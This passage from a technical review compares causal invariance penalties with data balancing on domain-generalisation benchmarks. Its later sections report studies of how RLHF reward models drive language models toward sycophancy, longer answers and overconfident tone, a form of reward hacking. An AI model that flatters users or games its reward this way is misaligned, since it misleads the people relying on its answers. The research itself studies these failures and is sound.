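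As β grows during training, the second term approaches λ times the smallest violation. The method assumes that a representation which predicts well can satisfy only the constraint that belongs to the true causal graph. It also assumes that one of three graphs generated the data and that the environments differ enough to tell the graphs apart.

The toy problem shows how the first assumption can fail. B satisfies φ ⊥ E, so its smallest violation is zero, like C's. If the background matches the bird in 90% of images in one environment and 85% in another, B's worst error is 15% and C's is 20%, so the objective favours the background.

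On synthetic data from the three graphs, SaCRL identified the correct graph in at least 95% of runs with 5,000 examples. With 2,000 examples from one of the graphs, it was correct in 71.5% of runs with two environments and 89% with three. In five tests based on published causal networks, it was correct in 75% to 95% of runs, but none of these networks was anti-causal.

On coloured digits, SaCRL chose the anti-causal constraint in 92% of runs and reached 45.2% accuracy, which is higher than the 27.2% for plain training but still below chance for two classes. IRM reached only 21.3% in the same comparison, against about 66% in the experiments of Creager and Lin, so the training setup probably lowered its accuracy.

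With a frozen image network, SaCRL improved average accuracy by 2.1 to 4.4 points over plain training on three benchmarks that test on new domains. But λ was chosen using accuracy on the test domain. The gain also disappeared (95.0% against 95.1%) when the whole network was trained on PACS with photographs held out. A statistical test rejected all three constraints on every PACS split, so the chosen constraint was at best an approximation.

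Computation may also be an obstacle. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct multi-environment datasets in which exhaustive search can identify the invariant feature from a moderate number of examples. Under a standard kind of hardness assumption, however, no polynomial-time algorithm can find it.

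## Benchmarks against plain training and data balancing

Researchers who introduce a penalty usually compare it with older methods themselves, and they know their own method best. Benchmark studies give every method the same data, network and number of tuning attempts. Under those conditions, the penalties have rarely done much better than plain training, and in the study closest to this report's subject, simply balancing the training data worked better than the penalties.

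### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite for methods that train on several domains and must then work on a new one. It had seven image datasets and nine methods, including plain training, IRM, DANN, CDANN and an MMD penalty. For each method and held-out domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random sets of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and λ), trained a network with each, and used validation data to pick one network. They repeated the study three times and trained 45,900 networks in total.

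In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, no method beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average. Plain training also beat the best published averages on the four datasets they compared, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, for example. They credit a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and say that some competing methods might also improve with these techniques. An expanded version of the comparison, with fourteen methods, led to the same conclusion a year later.

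DomainBed was not designed to test penalties on a recorded nuisance, because its methods are given only the domain E. In six of its seven datasets, a new domain changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to the label. In the seventh, the coloured digits, the association between colour and label is reversed in one of the three environments. The last two columns below are averages over these environments, with each held out in turn.

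| Method | Constraint | All seven datasets | Coloured digits, tuned on training environments | Coloured digits, tuned on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | None | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| MMD | φ ⊥ E | 66.8% | 51.8% | 63.4% |
| DANN | φ ⊥ E | 66.4% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| CDANN | φ ⊥ E given Y | 66.1% | 51.9% | 62.0% |
| IRM | Y ⊥ E given φ | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |

Both of those columns draw on the same trained networks and differ only in the validation data used to choose among them. The random search had therefore found IRM networks that were much more robust than plainly trained ones, but selecting by accuracy in the training environments missed them. MMD's gain is harder to explain, since colour alone satisfies φ ⊥ E. Perhaps colour and shape together violate it, so a strong penalty forces the network to drop one of them, and tuning on the test environment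 selects the runs that dropped colour.

Results also depend on the training environments. In experiments on the same digits, *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth environment. When colour had its usual association with the label there, the methods still failed in the reversed environment. When the added environment also had a reversed association, accuracy in the worst environment came much closer to accuracy in the others.

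Later benchmarks have mostly repeated DomainBed's finding. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists similar results on WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts, and in federated learning, where the training data stay with separate owners. It also cites a study of ten datasets in which methods that used additional unlabelled data often failed to beat plain training. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu (2024) warns that information about the test data can leak even into DomainBed's protocol, because researchers may choose the range of hyperparameters after seeing earlier test results. The protocol also allows different hyperparameters for each test domain, but a deployed model uses one set for every domain.

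### Results by type of shift

An average over many datasets can hide gains on one kind of shift. Wiles and colleagues found that pre-training and data augmentation helped in many cases, but the best method depended on the dataset and the shift. Ye and colleagues tested methods separately on benchmarks dominated by correlation shift and by diversity shift, and found that methods that did well on one type of shift had limitations on the other.

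In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used SubpopBench to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They tried 16 random sets of hyperparameters for each method and reran the best set with three random seeds. Without access to the nuisance values, the methods consistently improved worst-group accuracy on datasets with a spurious correlation or a rare class. They improved it little where some nuisance values were rare, and not at all where the test data contained nuisance values absent from the training data.

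Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains a network in the ordinary way and then retrains only its last layer on balanced validation data, had the best average over the 12 datasets, at 66.2% compared with 59.9% for plain training. On Waterbirds it reached 89.0%, compared with 69.1% for plain training. The Waterbirds result overstates DFR's advantage because Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background in the validation images, so a method that trains on them gets data without the spurious correlation.

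Yang and colleagues also balanced the training data separately for the last layer and for the earlier layers. On datasets with spurious correlations, balancing the data for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing it for the earlier layers lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. With plain training, the earlier layers had apparently learned the causal feature, but the last layer gave it too little weight. If so, a penalty that reshapes the whole representation changes layers that need little correction.

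SubpopBench, however, provides only indirect evidence about penalties. Its main comparison uses no group labels in training, so it leaves out IRM, MMD and CORAL (a related method that matches the means and covariances of features), which all require those labels. Worst-group accuracy is also an incomplete measure. On several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower precision on their worst class and less reliable probabilities.

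### A reversed correlation in text

The most direct test of penalties under a correlation shift is in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, the 2026 study of data pooled from several sources. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on six text datasets. In three, the nuisance was the source of the text:

- Clinical notes from two institutions, where the label was drug abuse.
- Notes from emergency and other hospital admissions, where the label was death in hospital.
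- Online posts from a white supremacist forum and synthetic text, where the label was hate speech.

In the other three, the nuisance was a patient's sex, whether a comment mentioned Black people, or whether a passage came from fiction.

The researchers subsampled each dataset so that both labels were equally common, as were both nuisance values. The nuisance value predicted the correct label in about 80% of the training examples and 20% of the test examples. For each dataset, they tried 16 random sets of hyperparameters for each of 18 methods, then trained each method's best set with five seeds. The table shows average accuracy under the reversed correlation for whichever of the two sources or groups had the lower accuracy.

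| Method | Nuisance is the source | Other nuisances |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 57% | 38% |
| Downsampling | 65% | 62% |
| Upsampling | 64% | 56% |
| LISA | 62% | 60% |
| DFR | 60% | 52% |
| IRM | 59% | 42% |
| MMD | 58% | 40% |
| DANN | 57% | 34% |
| CDANN | 56% | 38% |

Downsampling discards examples until all four combinations of label and nuisance are equally common, and upsampling repeats examples from the rare combinations. Both have the same aim as the importance weights for P°. Downsampling did best even though it kept only 40% of the training data, which for the drug-abuse notes is about 520 of 1,300 examples. LISA, which trains on blends of two examples, and DFR also use balanced sampling. Every method in the table that balances the data beat every method that does not.

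Balancing didn't solve the problem on every task. Even downsampling predicted death in hospital with only 47% accuracy in the worse source. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the notes may have contained little information that any method could use.

For plain training, the researchers also measured accuracy under shift throughout training. It never came close to the accuracy on data with the original correlation, so stopping at a different point would not have closed the gap.

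### Which constraint the penalties imposed

The theory in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* calls for the conditional constraint, which suits the experiments because subsampling is a form of selection. But of the penalties tested, only CDANN imposes it. MMD, CORAL, DANN and a contrastive method called CAD compare the representations of the two groups without conditioning on the label.

The limit that Zhao and Gordon proved applies to these marginal penalties. In the training data, 80% of labels are positive in one group and 20% in the other, so no model that satisfies marginal independence exactly can be more than 70% accurate on data like the training set. The theory predicts that the marginal penalties will fail to beat plain training, and their failure is not evidence against the conditional constraint.

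On the drug-abuse notes, CDANN equalled downsampling at 87%, but plain training already reached 83%. On hate speech, CDANN reached 45%, compared with 51% for plain training and 61% for downsampling. Imposing the right constraint was therefore not enough in practice, at least with adversarial training. The study did not test a conditional kernel penalty or the combination of balanced data and a penalty, which worked best in Makar and colleagues' experiments.

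Group DRO's result has a similar explanation. The version in this study minimises the loss of the worse source, not of the worst combination of label and source. In the toy problem, the rule that follows the background has an error of 10% on both water and land, while the rule that follows the bird has 20% on both, so this version would choose the background rule. In the study, it averaged 57% and 38%, the same as plain training.

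### Tuning on unshifted data

The choice of λ has the same difficulty. Suppose we have to choose between the two toy rules using validation data in which the background still matches the bird 90% of the time:

| Validation measure | Follow B (the background) | Follow C (the bird) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 80% | B |
| Accuracy on the worse label | 90% | 80% | B |
| Accuracy on the worse background | 90% | 80% | B |
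| Accuracy on the worst combination | 0% | 80% | C |

Only the last measure picks the robust rule. Reweighting the validation data to the balanced distribution would also work, since B's accuracy on that distribution is 50%.

In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, the validation data had the same correlation as the training data, and the researchers selected hyperparameters by worst-group accuracy. Their groups appear to be the sources, as in the third row, because worst-group accuracy changed almost linearly as they varied the correlation in the test data. Accuracy within a combination of label and source wouldn't change this way, since it doesn't depend on how common that combination is.

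Such a criterion tends to select weak penalties. The search covered MMD weights from 0.1 to 10, and the selected weight was about 0.1 in five of the six datasets. For CDANN, the range was 0.01 to 100, and the selected weight rounds to zero in two datasets. In those cases, the penalized training was close to plain training. But CDANN's weight was 0.8 on hate speech, so weak penalties do not account for all of its poor results. Balancing has a practical advantage because it has no λ that a misleading validation score could reduce to almost nothing.

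Yang and colleagues measured how much worst-group accuracy depends on the validation measure used to decide when to stop training. Without nuisance labels, stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that was on average 10.2 points below that of the best possible choice. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class reduced the gap to 2.4 points. The worst-class rule probably works because the weakest group in many of their datasets belongs to a rare class. In the toy problem, where the classes are equally common, the rule selects a classifier that relies on the background.

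### Why other studies found gains

The favourable results in earlier sections may still be correct. Kaur and colleagues avoided the difficulty just described by choosing λ on validation data that resembled the shifted test data. Any study that tunes on the standard Waterbirds validation set has a similar advantage, because its backgrounds are already balanced within each kind of bird. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, coloured digits and MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors. All the methods in that comparison used group labels to choose the final model.

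The strength of the correlation also differs. Yang and colleagues measured it as the mutual information between label and nuisance, scaled from 0 to 1. It was 0.67 for Waterbirds and 0.11 for CelebA, but at most 0.04 for six of the ten datasets with recorded nuisances, so a penalty has little to remove from those six. On the same scale, the toy problem scores 0.53 and the text experiments in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* score 0.28. In those text experiments, downsampling gained 8 points over plain training on one group of datasets and 24 on the other, so there was room to improve, and a weak correlation doesn't explain the penalties' poor results.

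The information a method has about the nuisance also matters. Veitch et al. and Kaur et al. gave their penalties the nuisance values and matched the constraint to the causal graph. DomainBed's methods had only environment labels, and most of the penalties in the text experiments had the nuisance values but the wrong constraint. None of the three benchmarks therefore repeats the conditions under which penalties did best. Most of the favourable studies also don't show that a penalty adds much to balancing, since many compare it mainly with plain training or other penalties.

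*DeconDTN-Toolkit* used one nuisance with two values. It points out that balancing by downsampling would leave very few examples if the nuisance had hundreds of rare values, such as a patient's other illnesses, and it describes continuous nuisances as an open problem. A penalty such as CIRCE can at least be computed for a continuous nuisance, but these benchmarks did not test it.

### Whether benchmarks contain the relevant shift

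Across many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data from the training distribution are also more accurate on shifted data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. A harmful correlation shift should produce the opposite pattern, because relying on the nuisance factor raises accuracy on the training distribution and lowers it on shifted data.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the pattern results from poorly chosen test data. They show that many popular benchmarks do not contain a shift in spurious correlations that harms performance, so plain training looks best on them. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one condition for a reliable test is that the non-causal correlation reverses or becomes sufficiently weak in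 the test data. The text experiments with the reversed correlation meet this condition, and in them accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict accuracy under shift, even among runs of the same method with different random seeds.

A benchmark can also contain the relevant shift in only some of its examples. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) uses a gradient-based search to find coherent subsets of test data on which accuracy on the line breaks down. It finds such subsets across widely used benchmarks whose overall averages did not reveal them. DomainBed's averages are therefore weak evidence that penalties cannot help with correlation shift, though they are still good evidence against using penalties as a general remedy for new domains.

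Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that even among benchmarks built around spurious correlations, the best methods on one could do poorly on another, and that some benchmarks do not measure performance meaningfully. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand. For clinical notes pooled from two hospitals, the text experiments would therefore be a better guide than Waterbirds.

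### Larger pretrained models

The three benchmarks mostly used ResNet-50 and BERT, which are small by current standards. Worst-group accuracy rose consistently when Yang and colleagues used models pre-trained on larger and more varied sets of images. New methods often start from stronger models, so it is hard to tell how much of the recent gains on benchmarks comes from the methods themselves. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025) examines whether fine-tuning methods have improved or only the models they start from. It finds that similarity between the test images and the pre-training data explains only part of the results.

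Zaazou and Thomas tested CLIP and SigLIP 2 on Waterbirds and found that scale had not removed the problem. Balancing still seems useful with pretrained models. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* cites a 2024 study by Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry, in which fine-tuning on a small balanced dataset could give a much more robust model than fine-tuning on a large unbalanced one. None of these benchmarks tested whether a conditional penalty would add anything to balanced fine-tuning of a large model.

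## Reward models for language models

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. To train one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit scores that predict the choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, with a charge for moving too far from its starting point. The label is the human choice. Nuisance factors include an answer's length, its formatting and its agreement with the user. Agreement at the expense of the facts is known as sycophancy.

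The language model changes in response to the scores, so training amplifies whatever the reward model depends on. In a version of the toy problem, one answer in each pair is long and the other short, and one is accurate and the other inaccurate. People choose the long answer in 90% of pairs and the accurate one in 80%, and length and accuracy are independent given the choice. As with the birds, plain training then adds 2.20 points to the score for a long answer and 1.39 for an accurate one. If a language model writes four answers to each prompt, each with an even chance of being long and, independently, of being accurate, the highest-scoring answer is long in 94% of cases and accurate in 74%. If the score counted only accuracy, these figures would be 50% and 94%.

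Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. Let g measure some behaviour, and let β be the strength of optimisation. Ideal training changes the average of g by

Cov(g, exp(βr)) / E[exp(βr)],

with both terms computed on the original model's answers. In the toy example, the share of long answers rises from 50% to 90% at β = 1 and to 99% at β = 2. To test the rule, they took prompts in which the user states a false belief and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30 to 40% of prompts. Selecting the best of more and more answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

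In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average length of a model's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (pieces of words). With a reward rescaled to discourage long answers, the average was 1,178.

### Causal reward modelling

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the counterfactual invariance of Veitch and colleagues to reward models. In its causal graph, the prompt and answer determine the true quality, which affects the human choice. The nuisance affects the text and also affects the choice directly, because it sways the people who compare answers. The part of the text that the nuisance doesn't affect is independent of the nuisance, so the marginal constraint follows, as it did for the helpfulness votes on reviews.

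Their penalty divides the answers into bins by nuisance value, such as ranges of length, and adds up the MMD between the rewards in every pair of bins. They call this the unconditional form. A conditional form computes the same penalty separately for preferred and rejected answers. The conditional form did better in their test of sycophancy, although their graph doesn't imply it.

For that test, the experimenters added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. After reinforcement learning, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with a plain reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. The conditional penalty worked best because the experimenters placed the phrase according to the label. The label therefore caused the nuisance,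 which calls for the conditional constraint.

The measure is lenient because it counts a prompt only if all 50 of its answers contain the phrase. The users in these prompts had the right answer, so the test measured a habit of wording rather than deference to users' mistakes.

A second experiment used product, restaurant and film reviews, filtered so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. This filtering is a form of selection, so the conditional constraint is again the appropriate one. The bias score below measures how far mentioning the concept shifts predictions towards one sentiment, with 0 meaning no shift. The figures are averages over three concepts, ignoring the direction of the bias. Accuracy is for reviews that mention the concept.

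| Reviews and measure | Plain | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Yelp, accuracy | 70% | 98% | 99% |
| IMDB, bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| IMDB, accuracy | 74% | 88% | 58% |
| Amazon, bias | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Amazon, accuracy | 67% | 65% | 82% |

The conditional penalty left the least bias on all three, but its accuracy on IMDB was close to chance, and random guessing would also remove the bias. The unconditional penalty did better on a test of discrimination by age, race and sex, where the association had not been added artificially. The average discrimination score was 0.121 with the plain reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. Both penalties also gave a better trade-off between win rate and brevity than a plain reward model with a length penalty.

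In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) retested Wang and colleagues' method with a smaller network. They varied how often the nuisance matched the preferred answer at test time and measured the worst accuracy across these settings. Their own method, CARD, splits the representation in two, uses HSIC to make one part independent of the nuisance, and computes the reward from that part alone.

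| Reward model | Sycophancy, worst accuracy | Concepts, worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47% | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The MMD penalty helped only a little here, and accuracy on concepts stayed well below chance. CARD's advantage doesn't come mainly from independence, because a reward model trained on both parts of CARD's representation, including the part meant to hold the nuisance, already reached 55% on concepts.

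### Correlation and mutual information

Several methods penalise the Pearson correlation between reward and length. This is a marginal constraint that detects only linear dependence.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* introduces DIR, a method that uses mutual information instead. For each pair, DIR subtracts the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's. A small network predicts from this difference whether the preferred answer is longer, and the penalty is the CLUB estimate of mutual information built on this network. Because the preferred answer always comes first, every pair has the same label, so DIR in effect imposes the conditional constraint.

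On a benchmark of answer pairs, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.533 to 0.468. The next table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks after reinforcement learning with different rewards.

| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 62.8% | 55.7% |
| Public reward model, no correction | 63.3% | 56.9% |
| Fixed charge per token | 61.4% | 56.5% |
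| Correlation penalty (ALBM) | 63.9% | 57.7% |
| Mutual-information penalty (DIR) | 66.2% | 59.3% |

DIR did best on both models, and on the first it shortened answers from 754 to 679 tokens. But most of its 3.4-point average gain over the untrained starting point came from one trivia benchmark, where accuracy rose from 33% to 56%. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks was 0.9 points.

The correlation penalty and DIR reduced formatting bias about equally well. The training data included a few planted pairs, falsely labeled to show that people preferred an answer with bold text or lists to the same answer without them. A reward model trained without a penalty chose bold text in 89.0% of comparisons and lists in 92.5%, where 50% would be neutral. The correlation penalty reduced these rates to 50.5% and 53.0%, and DIR reduced them to 51.2% and 52.0%.

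Strengthening the penalty by raising λ from 1 to 10 increased DIR's accuracy from 47.9% to 64.4% on the benchmark's hard comparisons but reduced it from 88.9% to 74.9% on easy ones, where superficial cues usually point to the better answer. Penalties for different nuisances can weaken each other. In a test with planted sycophantic phrases, a penalty on sycophancy alone raised accuracy on adversarial pairs from 82.6% to 88.6%, but adding a length penalty lowered it to 84.4%.

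*BiasReducer* (2026) edits a finished reward model without retraining it, choosing which dependence to reduce for each new dataset. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds pairs of answers that differ mainly in superficial ways to the training data and labels them as ties. This is similar to the pair-based methods for images.

### When a longer answer is better

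Length can affect the quality of a response, whereas the background of a photograph has no bearing on what kind of bird it shows. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a correction for length, acknowledges that the right correlation between preference and length may not be zero. Thorough explanations tend to be longer, and some users ask for long answers. In that case length is partly a causal feature, and making the reward fully independent of length discards it.

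What we want is a reward that doesn't depend on length among answers of equal quality. Suppose 70% of long answers and 30% of short ones are good, and people approve of 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, whatever their length. A perfect reward, 1 for good and 0 for bad, then has these gaps between long and short answers:

| Comparison | Gap in average reward |
|---|---|
| All answers | 0.40 |
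| Answers with the same human label | 0.27 |
| Answers of the same quality | 0 |

The marginal penalty penalizes even the perfect reward, because that reward has a gap of 0.40 between long and short answers. Conditioning on the label removes only part of the gap, because the label is a noisy record of quality. Among approved answers, 90% of the long ones are good, compared with 63% of the short ones. Conditioning on quality would solve the problem, but developers who could observe quality for every answer would have little need for a reward model.

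Observed data may not separate length from quality at all. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to judge answers, the answer built to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that few of the changes tested in reward model training reduced the correlation with length while keeping good accuracy.

Mathematics is an exception, because one can check the answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) wrote three solutions to each school problem: a short correct one, an incorrect one of similar length, and a correct one more than twice as long. A reward model that ignores length should prefer each correct solution to the incorrect one equally often. An older reward model favoured the long solutions. Several recent models, whose developers had curated the data to counter length bias, favoured short ones and sometimes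 preferred a short incorrect solution to a long correct one.

To correct this, Fein and colleagues took the average difference in features between long and short correct solutions and removed that direction from the network's last layer. This narrowed the gap for both kinds of reward model without a clear loss of accuracy. The same method failed for sycophancy. On questions that the five reward models got right without a suggestion from the user, they preferred a wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases when the user suggested it. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

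### Optimising against the corrected reward

A penalty constrains the reward model on a fixed set of comparisons, but reinforcement learning then produces answers from a different distribution. The guarantee of constant risk allows the correlation between label and nuisance to change, but it relies on the distribution of text given both staying the same. Reinforcement learning can change that distribution too, because it searches for new text that scores well.

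Removing one nuisance also strengthens selection on the remaining features. In the toy example, removing length raised the share of accurate answers from 74% to 94%, because selection then acted on accuracy alone. If the second feature had been a confident tone instead of accuracy, the share of confident-sounding answers would have risen by the same amount.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed a shift of this kind in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small language model with a public reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. At the highest penalty, answers shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. However, Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model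 already gave long answers lower scores, so the penalty probably corrected in the wrong direction. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the harm a misjudged correction can do than of a general flaw in penalties.

The choice of measurement can also make a correction look successful. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that adjusts scores for length. Across all prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four most recent reward models had negative correlations after the correction, and three of these were stronger than the correlations before it.

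Only the second kind of correlation, among answers to the same prompt, affects training, because adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted human comparisons nor the best policy. A network can therefore reduce any penalty that pools prompts, including the binned penalty of Wang and colleagues, by lowering all its scores on prompts that attract long answers, without changing how it ranks answers to the same prompt. DIR is less exposed to this weakness because it compares answers within a pair.

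Fein and colleagues found that some gains persisted when they used their corrected reward models to choose the best of 64 answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation with length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and win rates adjusted for length improved for four of the five models. On school mathematics, accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Choosing among finished answers is also a milder test than reinforcement learning, which can move a model much further from its original distribution.

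*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how sensitive full training can be to the strength of a length correction. The uncorrected score favoured short answers, and training on it made answers 35% shorter. Full correction made them 34% longer, and no intermediate strength produced a large, lasting gain in accuracy. The corrected score still correlated with length, at −0.26 among correct answers and +0.22 among incorrect ones. Opposite correlations like these can largely cancel when all answers are pooled.

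Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of those answers is known. The same corrected reward can have either effect, depending on the language model that trains against it. They recommend running the optimisation with at least two different starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence needed. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a large reasoning model, similarly reports that correcting length bias before reinforcement learning often failed once training began. Its developers therefore monitored answer length throughout training and recalibrated the reward model whenever answers grew longer without getting better.
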